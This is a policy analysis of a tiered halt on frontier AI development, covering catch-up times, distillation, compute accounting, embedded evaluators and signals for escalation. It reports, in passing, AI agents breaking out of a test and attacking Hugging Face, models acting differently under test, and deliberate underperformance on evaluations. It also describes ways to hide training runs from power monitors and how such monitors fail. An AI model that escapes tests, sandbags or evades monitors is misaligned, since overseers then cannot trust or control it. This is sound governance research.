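Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and the leader and follower in it are countries. Applying them to companies is an inference, and for neighbours on a watch list, whose compute is closer to the leader's, the lower rows are probably the better guide. For a follower that gets no help from the leader, Gan gives the catch-up time at the start of a pause as

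time = ln(1 + (1 − e^(−γ*L*)) / κ) / γ

Here *L* is the raw lead in months, γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity (about 0.058), and κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. κ is the square root of the ratio of the follower's compute to the leader's. Suppose developer B from the example in the first section, at a compute distance of 2.5, also has 40% of A's total compute. Then κ is 0.63. If B is three months behind, it needs about four months to reach A's level by itself, and less if it can learn from A.

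Diffusion can also last longer when there are several followers. In Gan's model, the follower has only one leader to learn from, so diffusion fades once that leader halts. When A halts, B continues training and C can keep learning from B, so diffusion to C doesn't fade until B halts too.

### What the measured lags show

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap may have narrowed recently. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A joint US-UK government assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, put Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, about six months behind US models in cyber capabilities.

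Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models from any country have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. These averages cover a different period from the one for China, so comparing them is of little use in judging who is faster. The open-weight lag matters to a regulator because once an open-weight developer reaches the trigger and publishes its model, every other developer can download a model with that capability the same day.

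All these figures are raw leads, and most date a model from its public release. ChinaTalk's December 2026 synthesis notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, and it adds two months to the US lead to account for this. A trigger test on an unreleased model would measure the lead from an earlier date than Epoch AI's method does, so the lead at the time of a halt could be closer to nine months than seven.

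The synthesis also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States if it couldn't follow it at all, compared with six to seven now. This estimate rests mainly on work by the Institute for Progress. The top US companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, and on past trends that alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute then used the scarce evidence on distillation, including DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months by training on American models' outputs. In Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

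ChinaTalk suggests that the true benefit is larger, because distillation is only one of the ways a company can gain from following a leader. Training datasets and practice environments that cost a leading company a premium may sell for a tenth of the price a few months later. Companies also learn from blog posts, gossip and theft. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another.

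The lag of 13 to 14 months without following helps to bound the catch-up time after a halt, though the two are not the same. If China's independent effort is 13 to 14 months behind and keeps growing at the usual rate, it would reach the halted level in that time with no help. Access to the halted model would shorten that, though probably not below the present raw lead of six to seven months. Gan's 12 months is towards the long end of this range.

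The two approaches disagree about a follower that loses all help. The Institute for Progress expects its lag to grow and then stabilize. In Gan's simple version, the follower moves at a fifth of the leader's pace, so its lag keeps growing. The two can be reconciled if distillation accounts for about half of diffusion. Halving δ in the simple version doubles the lag at which the follower keeps pace from 6 months to 12, close to the Institute's change from 6.5 to 13. The match is only suggestive, because nobody has measured distillation's share of diffusion.

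Nobody has observed how a trailing developer progresses after a frontier developer stops, either. The closest thing to an experiment is the recent effort to cut Chinese companies off from American chips and models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of open-weight models could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But the restrictions on chips and distillation tightened at about the same time, so a longer lag would not show which restriction had caused it. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to chips.

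### How much a follower can learn from a finished model

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods and training on the leader's outputs. Only invention gives it a chance of overtaking the leader. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Even a developer that understood a new method at once would need perhaps three months for a training run.

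Distillation, which means training on a finished model's answers, saves a follower the most compute. It lets the follower skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which takes American developers a great deal of compute. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can match a broad set of frontier capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The savings on a narrow skill can be much greater.

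The benefit seems to fade near the top, as Gan assumes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while the largest of four models trained on its answers scored 72.6% and the smallest 28.9%. The student models had fewer active parameters (the weights in use at any one time), which explains part of the shortfall. Epoch AI also expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning to develop reasoning across many kinds of task. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, translated in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said the practice could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult "to truly surpass" the original.

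In a tiered halt, though, a follower only has to reach the trigger, which the halted model may have passed by a wide margin. If so, a student model slightly less capable than its teacher could still have the dangerous ability. Gan's formula would then overstate the time available, because it measures the time to full equality.

### If the halted model stays on sale

The 12-month figure is for a follower that keeps learning from the halted model, so withdrawing the model from sale would slow the follower down. In Gan's fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on its hardware, lengthens it to 13.3 months. If diffusion stopped completely at the halt, catching up would take about 20 months according to the formula for a follower without help, because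 Gan puts the follower's own research capacity at only 0.13 of the leader's.

No regulator could expect catching up to take the full twenty months, because former employees would still know how the model works and rivals would still have the answers they had already collected from it. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. A rival that saw a halt coming would have a strong reason to collect more before losing access to the model.

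A halted developer could also keep selling the model and make it harder to copy. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be harvesting data. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have reduced how much distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but that it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already provide access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data.

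Programming ability is especially hard to protect from copying. Even when a company hides its model's reasoning, a customer can see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on that record and check the code by running it. This is a problem if the trigger is the ability to automate AI research, since much of that research is writing software.

A halted developer would have a financial reason to keep selling access to its model. The AI Futures Project suggests, as one option for a pause, making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers, which would prevent training and preserve revenue. This would also give distillers the widest possible access to a model that had stopped changing. Normally, the answers a follower collects go out of date when the leader releases a better model. During a halt, the follower could spend months finding out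 which questions produce the most useful training data, so diffusion might fade more slowly than Gan assumes. Selling only to selected customers would reduce this risk but bring in less revenue.

Defences also delay the follower longer if they begin before the halt. In the simple version of the model, halving the diffusion rate on the day of the halt lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. If the rate had halved long before, the follower would have fallen back towards a 12-month lag and would need about 24 months to catch up.

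### If someone steals the model or its methods

If stealing the leader's methods instantly halved the six-month gap in the simple example, it would cut the follower's catch-up time by only about a third, from 12 months to about eight, because diffusion gives the follower little help with the remaining half. This estimate assumes that the follower's own research stays as slow as before. Better methods would probably speed up that research too, shortening the catch-up time further.

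A trailing developer that steals the halted developer's weights catches up at once, so estimates of lag or diffusion don't apply. It needs only enough chips to run the model, far fewer than it would need to train one, and it can then build a stronger model from the copy. The AI Futures Project says US companies are far from having security that would keep out a determined state. It argues that racing ahead could therefore give China superhuman capabilities soon after American companies develop them, and that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead.

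That argument works only if the security improves. A halted developer's weights remain valuable to thieves as long as its model is the most capable one, and a long halt gives intruders more time to try to steal them.

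## Strict checks on the halted developer, light checks on the watch list

During the months a follower needs to catch up, inspectors must confirm that the halted developer has stopped and notice when a developer on the watch list is about to reach the trigger.

Confirming the halt takes more effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many things one party might want to confirm about another's AI work, including its computing resources, the properties of a training run and the results of safety tests. For a halt, Lifland distinguishes two tasks: showing that developer A from the earlier example is doing no prohibited training on its declared chips, and showing that it is doing none anywhere else. Verifiers can check the declared chips by examining records of what each one does. Even perfect records from A's own data centres would not reveal training that A had moved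 to a rented one, so verifiers could also compare A's declared stock of chips with its purchase records and cloud-computing bills, and interview its staff.

### Accounting for every hour of computing

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a four-step procedure for producing the verified disclosures that Lifland calls for. In the first step, the company logs every job its chips run, recording the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For a research job, the entry also names the person responsible and includes the code, the datasets and links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. An auditor can use those links to trace a training run back to its origin, even if an AI agent launched it.

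Entries for inference (running a finished model) record the model, the account that used it, the number of tokens, and whether the results go into later training. They also include the full conversation, unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping it. Auditors can measure how much computing customers with such contracts use, but can't read what the model did for them.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sorts the workloads, partly with AI and partly by hand. The main distinction is between capability work and everything else. Capability work includes training stronger models, preparing data for them, running experiments to improve algorithms, and using models internally for any of these. Research that improves both safety and capability counts as capability work. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define the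 boundary precisely. They think this matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains under another label.

In the example of a company without restrictions, capability research takes 64% of computing and serving customers takes 19%. Misuse safeguards and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle because chips are on standby, broken or newly installed. The last 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the results. Counting it as capability work brings the capability total to 66%. In the example of a company that has slowed down, capability work falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

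The third step is to publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, with the method and an estimate of the error. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen in proportion to the computing they used. If a tenth of the computing outside that category is really capability work under a false label, the chance that 30 independent draws include at least one such project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance falls to 45%, though six reports over a quarter would raise it to 97%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

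Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. The auditor needs some assurance that the log is accurate, and the company wants to keep its secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to satisfy both. Devices on the data centre's network record evidence of what the chips are doing. The company keeps this evidence and gives the auditor only a signed hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Later, the auditor picks records at random, and the company has to enter the originals into a secure computer that releases only the information both sides agreed on beforehand. The company therefore can't alter a record undetected after learning that the auditor has picked it. The method covers only hardware that the devices are connected to.

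### How much a 6% error could hide

Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because limits would give companies a strong reason to get around it. They worry most that companies would use computing outside their systems or do capability work under another label. Both can happen without a deliberate lie if staff learn to meet the letter of a target. Executives might also deceive the auditors, or staff might deceive the executives. They recommend that companies publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty, because a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a reason to check them. Companies would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures later.

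They claim that auditors could use additional measures to limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure, though this is an estimate for a system nobody has built yet. Even 6% may be too much for a halt. If it means 6% of all A's computing, and A owns the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, the error could hide the work of 30,000 chips. At 35% of peak speed, those chips would need three years to repeat A's run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which gives auditors plenty of time to find them. A year into the halt, though, methods six times as efficient would cut this to six months. Post-training the halted model further could take much less time.

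Compute accounting is therefore better suited to a slowdown than to a halt. An error of six percentage points changes how fast a company moves if it may use 20% of its computing for capability work, but the same error could hide an entire research programme if the company may use none.

### When all computing serves customers

In the AI Futures Project's simplest option for a pause, all of a company's computing serves outside customers or stands idle. Auditors only have to confirm that the customers are real and that the company doesn't train on the results. There are no experiments, so auditors don't have to decide whether one improves safety or capability. The AI Futures Project thinks that harsh penalties, interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough, though it would prefer auditors with the same access as privileged employees. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also starts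 by distinguishing chips that run old models from chips that train new ones. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

This kind of halt still leaves A several ways to progress. If A expects to set off the trigger, it could generate training data beforehand and save it. Its engineers could keep making the model cheaper to run, which would let it reason for longer at the same cost, so it may perform better without any more training. Another company could use A's model to produce training data and sell it back to A. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by forbidding halted companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Lifland points out that an outside customer could also use the model for AI research and pass the findings back to A, which would be harder for auditors to detect than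 a data purchase.

The rule also prevents useful work, because A needs computing power to develop the safeguards that would let it resume. The AI Futures Project suggests setting aside a share of that computing power for safety research and requiring the company to publish the code and results, with few exceptions. A company that used this share for capability work would be doing that work for its rivals' benefit. The share would start at around 5%, which would be tolerable even if the company misused all of it, and might rise to 25%.

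Publication works less well when only one developer has stopped. The AI Futures Project designed its rule for companies that are all under the same restrictions, but B and C are still free to train and could use A's published work to improve their next models. A tiered halt would probably work better with the project's alternative, in which auditors check the safety work privately and estimate how much it would improve the company's models.

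### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who works only from records can miss things that every researcher at the company knows. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the first step of Amodei's September proposal was to place independent evaluators inside companies and give them lasting access, much like an employee's, to internal systems, training and safety practices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This happened long before release, when outsiders traditionally had nothing to test. Risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises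 a test.

Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that METR may say what kind of information was removed and whether METR agrees with the removal. Most outside evaluators at Anthropic get less access. Some, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

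Another difficulty is keeping evaluators independent of the developer they check. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If A chose and paid the people who certified its halt, B and C would have good reason to doubt them.

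A separate METR project shows how much outsiders can learn with good access and how little of it they may be able to publish. METR examined Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. But METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said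 that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster.

These removals may matter less for a halt than they seem to. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and a regulator mainly needs one conclusion, whether A has trained past the permitted level. The regulator could also read the full evidence in confidence, but rivals and foreign governments couldn't and would have to trust the evaluators.

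OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. It can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, later attributed the gap between promise and practice at both companies partly to their need to protect intellectual property.

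None of these evaluators is responsible for confirming that a company has stopped training. METR's study of Anthropic comes closest, since a team that can measure whether internal capabilities are rising faster could also check whether they have stopped rising. Evaluators and compute accounting would support each other, because an evaluator working among the researchers may hear of a training run missing from the log.

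### A minimum package for the watch list

B and C haven't crossed the trigger, so the regulator has less reason to demand their code or put people in their offices. Existing laws and proposals contain most of what light checks would need.

The most basic duty is to declare chips, including rented ones, with their type, number and location. This duty has to cover more developers than the watch list does, so that the regulator knows who belongs on the list. Anthropic has proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. All four developers in the example have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, so a law with this scope could also cover D if D met one of the financial tests. The regulator would then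 see D approaching the watch list.

Developers on the watch list would also give notice of large runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above its compute limit has high-impact capabilities, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model meets this condition, or after the developer learns that it will. This deadline would be weak for a watch list, because a developer could meet it after its run had started.

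The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead requires approval before any run in its middle tier, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP. Those thresholds are too low to use here, since B's largest run is 400 times the upper limit, but the procedure could carry over. Because A's run is at 10²⁷ FLOP and the watch list ends at a distance of ten, B and C might have to give notice of any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The notice would state the run's planned size, site and starting date. Approval and monitoring would begin only at the approach line. Officials would have to lower the 10²⁶ figure as methods improved, and require notice of major post-training too.

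The package also includes capability tests. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to test their models and to publish safety frameworks and system cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and risks). METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is better suited to a watch list. Under this template, developers behind the frontier run cheap tests and send the scores to an outside auditor every three to six months, with a forecast of when their models will pass certain limits. If a model reaches any of the limits, heavier measures begin immediately. Evaluators test directly for dangerous abilities, and repeat the tests at least every six months and whenever effective compute has grown fourfold.

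The template's reference scores date from 2024, so any developer near today's frontier would exceed them. A regulator would need harder tests but could keep the template's method for ruling out abilities. Evaluators look for an easier task that a model could almost certainly do if it could do the dangerous one, then try hard to get the model to do it, using extra training and the best available tools. In the example, the trigger is the ability to run a research project for several weeks. If B's model can't complete a two-day project even with that help, evaluators don't need to run the longer test.

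Doing this properly takes time and access that evaluators often lack. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers get days instead of weeks before a release, and many share a single connection to the model with strict limits on use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Developers may also train a model to underperform. The AI Futures Project expects evaluators to detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having automated auditors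 search the company's research for signs of it. The search requires internal access that the light level doesn't provide.

Incident reports can reveal an ability between tests. If B's agents broke into another company's servers during an experiment, as OpenAI's did in July, the regulator would want to know that week. The FRONTIER Act would require such reports, and summaries of the risks from internal models. After a first look at the bill, Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #179 Part 2* as turning the California and New York approach into federal law. The internal summaries matter more to a watch list than anything a company publishes at release, because a model could reach the trigger months before then.

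The regulator can check some of this from outside. Data centres and their power supplies are large and visible, as War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes. Suppose B declares 100,000 H100s at one site, and each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its cooling and networking. The site should draw about 140 megawatts at full load. If the grid operator reports 210 megawatts, B has to explain a load equal to another 50,000 chips. The reading alone would not prove a violation, because the explanation may be innocent and newer chips do more computing with the same power.

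### What each level detects, misses and exposes

The table compares the main measures at the two levels. Strict checks would include the light ones as well.

| Level | Measure | Detects | Misses | Exposes to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Compute accounting | Prohibited work on declared chips | Work on other chips, some mislabelled research | Code, datasets and usage records, unless they stay in a secure system |
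| Strict | Embedded evaluators | Secret plans, problems known to staff | Whatever staff conceal | Unreleased models, research methods |
| Light | Declared chips | Growth in what a developer could train | How it uses the chips | Size and location of data centres |
| Light | Notice of large runs | A planned approach to the trigger | Runs the developer doesn't declare | Size and timing of its next model |
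| Light | Capability tests | Finished models near the trigger | Runs in progress, deliberate underperformance | Abilities of unreleased models |
| Light | Incident reports | Dangerous behaviour between tests | Incidents that nobody notices or reports | Security weaknesses |
| Light | Power use | Unexplained load at a known site | What the chips are doing, unknown sites | Little beyond the site's size |

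The last column gives one reason not to apply strict checks to every developer. War on the Rocks argues that each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information, while protecting that information leaves more doubt. In a tiered halt, a leak from A would be especially harmful because B and C are allowed to act on it.

### Three tests of the light level

Suppose B owns 300,000 H100s and declares all of them, but tells the regulator they are serving customers when they are training a model. The chip count is correct, the power use matches it, and B files no notice of a training run. At 35% of peak speed, B needs about 110 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If it starts just after a quarterly test, evaluators who return on day 90 will find only B's older models. B finishes 20 days later and has a model as large as A's for ten weeks before the next test, when it still might not submit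 the model.

Sampling B's logs would probably uncover this, but at the light level the regulator doesn't have them. As a compromise, the regulator could have the recording devices installed at B's data centres and collect only the hashes. B's secrets would stay with B, and nobody would open the records while B remained on the watch list. If the regulator later moved B to strict checks, inspectors could examine what its chips had been doing in earlier months. B would know this from the beginning, which would make a false declaration riskier. The light level would then require more than a set of forms, since someone would have to install and guard the devices.

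Suppose C declares all the chips it owns but not a large cluster it rents abroad. C's own sites use no more power than before, and its tests show nothing until the new model is ready. Only C and the cloud provider know about the deal. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for a know-your-customer scheme for computing providers, similar to banks' duties to identify their clients. If providers had to report large customers, the regulator could compare their reports with C's declaration. A provider generally knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but may not know what they are for. If a customer spread its work over several providers, officials would have to combine the reports to see its full size. A provider in a country outside the scheme would report nothing.

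Strict checks would do better here because inspectors could read C's bills and question its finance staff. Even these checks might fail, since outside computing is one of the two problems that worry Dean and Larsen most.

The hardest case is a developer, E, that nobody listed. E has declared no chips, given no notice and taken no test, so nearly every part of the light level is missing. It might not have broken any rule. At 35% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 79 million H100-hours, which would cost around $160 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Even if E spent four times that on experiments, its total would be about $800 million, below the $1 billion in Anthropic's proposed scope. If E also earned less than $500 million from AI, it would have no duties under that proposal, even though it would belong on the watch list, at a distance of exactly ten from A.

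For this reason, the duty to declare chips and large runs should depend only on a company's compute, even if the more expensive duties apply only to rich companies. An honest E would then declare itself. If E hid its compute, the regulator would have to search for it, which can cost far more than checking a known site. Power data helps only after someone has a reason to look at a particular building. Without such a reason, the regulator would probably first hear of E when it released a model or when one of its employees came forward.

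## When light checks turn into a wider halt

Light checks are useful only if the regulator can act on them in time. The approach line is the level below the trigger at which a watched developer becomes subject to stricter measures. It must be low enough for the regulator to notice that a developer has crossed it, decide what to do and stop the developer before it reaches the trigger.

Gan applies a similar condition to two countries that have both paused: the time needed to detect a secret advance and respond to it must be shorter than the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own development, which it can do without the follower's consent. In a tiered halt, the regulator would instead stop the follower, which requires legal authority over that company or help from its government.

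### How long a response takes

If developers on the watch list report every three months, one that crosses the capability trigger the day after a report can go unnoticed for almost three months. If the regulator then needs a month to decide and another to stop the developer, the halt comes almost five months after the crossing. Engineers can end a training job in minutes, but the last month also has to cover a possible appeal and confirming that the job hasn't moved to other chips.

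The rival in the earlier example, at a compute distance of 5, needed 12, 7.1, 5.7, 4.4 or 3.4 months to reach the trigger, depending on how fast its methods improved. A five-month response is fast enough in the first three cases but too slow in the last two. If the rival repeats the triggering run on the 100,000 chips it already has, the run takes 165 days and the regulator acts with only 13 days to spare. If the rival's methods were twice as efficient, the run would take 83 days and finish long before the regulator acted.

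Monthly reports shorten the response to three months. That is within all five margins, the tightest by less than two weeks, but still about a week too slow for the 83-day run. If the developer gave advance notice of large runs, the regulator could start deciding before the run began and would then need only two months, which would be fast enough.

The regulator can also put the line further below the trigger. If a developer's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* × *a* each year and a response takes *R* years, the line must be at a distance greater than

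(*g* × *a*)^*R*

The table gives the result for training runs that grow fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Months to the trigger from a distance of 5 | Line needed with quarterly reports (5-month response) | Line needed with monthly reports (3-month response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3x | 7.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 6x | 5.7 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 16x | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| 60x | 3.4 | 10.8 | 4.2 |

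The line at a distance of two in the four-developer example looks too close to the trigger. With quarterly reports, that line works only if methods don't improve. If methods improve 6x a year, the line has to be at a distance of about 4, and B, at 2.5, would already be past it on the day A halts. B would need only about 3.2 months to reach the trigger, so inspectors should start strict checks at B in March instead of waiting for its notice in September. At 60x a year, quarterly reports would be too slow even for a developer that had just joined the watch list at a distance of ten.

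Slow responses also shorten the time an agreement can last. In Gan's main example, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months if they can respond to a violation at once. A one-month delay reduces this to 14.8 months, and a two-month delay to 10.9. Catch-up times shrink as chips accumulate during the pause, so a ten-month delay in discovering a violation would be safe at the start of the pause but too long a year into it.

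All this assumes that developers report honestly. If a developer hides its work, inspectors may find it at any time or not at all. Gan models such discoveries as random, averaging *m* a month, so the chance of at least one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a margin of 5.7 months and two months set aside to decide and stop, inspectors have 3.7 months to find a violation. If finding one takes three months on average, they have a 71% chance of doing so in time. To raise that to 90%, they would need to cut the average to 1.6 months.

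### Signals that a developer is close

Four kinds of evidence could put a developer over the approach line: a declared training run above a set size, enough chips to reach the trigger within a set time, a test result within a set margin of the trigger, and a loss of visibility. A false alarm puts a developer that is far from the trigger under strict checks, while a miss lets a developer reach the trigger under light ones.

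A declared run is the simplest signal because the developer supplies it. If A's run used 10²⁷ FLOP and the line is set at a quarter of that, any planned run above 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would bring in inspectors. Some of these runs would be harmless, such as one that uses inefficient methods or trains a model only to forecast the weather. A very efficient run or the post-training of an older model could stay below the line. A dishonest developer could also report a training run as serving customers.

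Power meters may help detect dishonest declarations. During training, thousands of chips work in step, so a data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight methods tested for hiding a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the program detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If a regulator applied the daily test to 20 honest sites, it would get about seven false alarms a year.

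The disguise also made training less efficient. In small experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator needed 93% to 267% more computation to get an equally good model. If that held at full scale, a developer with 300,000 H100s would need seven to 13 months to match A's run while disguising its own, compared with 110 days without the disguise. A meter that sometimes misses a run can therefore still give the regulator more time. But nobody has shown that the results carry over from simulations to a real data centre with an operator who wants to cheat.

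Chip counts can give a warning before any run starts. At 35% of peak speed, a developer needs about 217,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in five months, or 363,000 to complete it in three. The regulator could therefore begin strict checks at 217,000 chips if it relies on quarterly reports. This would catch some companies that use nearly all their chips to serve customers, and it would miss chips that a developer rents in secret. If methods became six times as efficient over a year, the threshold would fall to 36,000 H100s, and many more companies would reach it. New data centres also give some warning, but perhaps not much. The fastest construction of a frontier site so far took around four months, according to Epoch AI data cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

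A capability test measures what the regulator cares about more directly. The leading score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rises by 14 points a year, so a regulator that takes five months to respond needs a margin of about 6 points, and one that takes three months needs 3.5. Testing could raise a false alarm if a developer had trained its model for the tests, and it could miss a developer that had trained its model to underperform or that finished a stronger model just after a test. Because the general index can miss the trigger ability, the regulator should use the index to decide whom to test and a direct test of that ability to decide whom to halt.

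The last signal, loss of visibility, covers missing reports, broken meters, inspectors turned away and chips that have disappeared from a site. Most of these events will have innocent causes. A regulator can tolerate short failures if it keeps track of their total length. A developer with 300,000 H100s could complete about 6% of a run as large as A's in a week without monitoring, and all of it in four months.

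A monitor can also fail while appearing to work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes one that compares the electric current a chip draws with a record of the operator's declared work. When the record left out one ordinary stage of running a model, the monitor flagged every instance of that stage, although nobody had cheated. When the record included some training, the monitor learned to treat training as normal and stopped flagging it. A routine test may not reveal the fault, because the monitor can still flag more than 99% of ordinary training while missing other runs. Chips that the regulator never counted don't register as a loss of visibility, because the regulator never saw them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that governments may refuse to let anyone track the chips in their military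 data centres.

Using all four signals reduces misses but produces more false alarms. Suppose each has a 5% chance of a false alarm per developer per quarter, and five developers are on the watch list. If the signals are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, each quarter. If escalation requires two signals at the same developer, the chance of a false escalation is 7%. A reasonable rule would be to start strict checks after any one signal and to order a halt only when a second signal or the inspectors confirm the first.

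### Stricter checks for one developer or a halt for all

When B crosses the line, the regulator could apply strict checks to B alone, halt B, or halt everyone on the watch list. Strict checks on B do the least harm if the alarm is false. They also don't punish C for something B did, and they give inspectors time to find out whether B's planned model is likely to have the trigger ability.

The argument for a wider halt is that B's progress toward the trigger is also evidence about C's. Both companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, and C can learn from B as long as B continues. If C is only a few months behind, the regulator may have to start on C almost as soon as it finishes with B.

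*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, widens the halt much sooner. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers pause too, however far behind they are, while they all investigate the model. Nobody has to measure how close each developer is or worry about widening the halt too late, but companies far from the danger also have to stop. The proposal also notes that competitors who agree to pause together may violate antitrust law. A regulator's order would be easier to defend than a private agreement.

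A halt that comes too late is also a far worse mistake than one that comes too early. Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch the small clusters that could run it as well as the large ones that could train another. Deleting the model may not help, because training leaves many copies on different machines and nobody knows how to prove to another country that all of them are gone.

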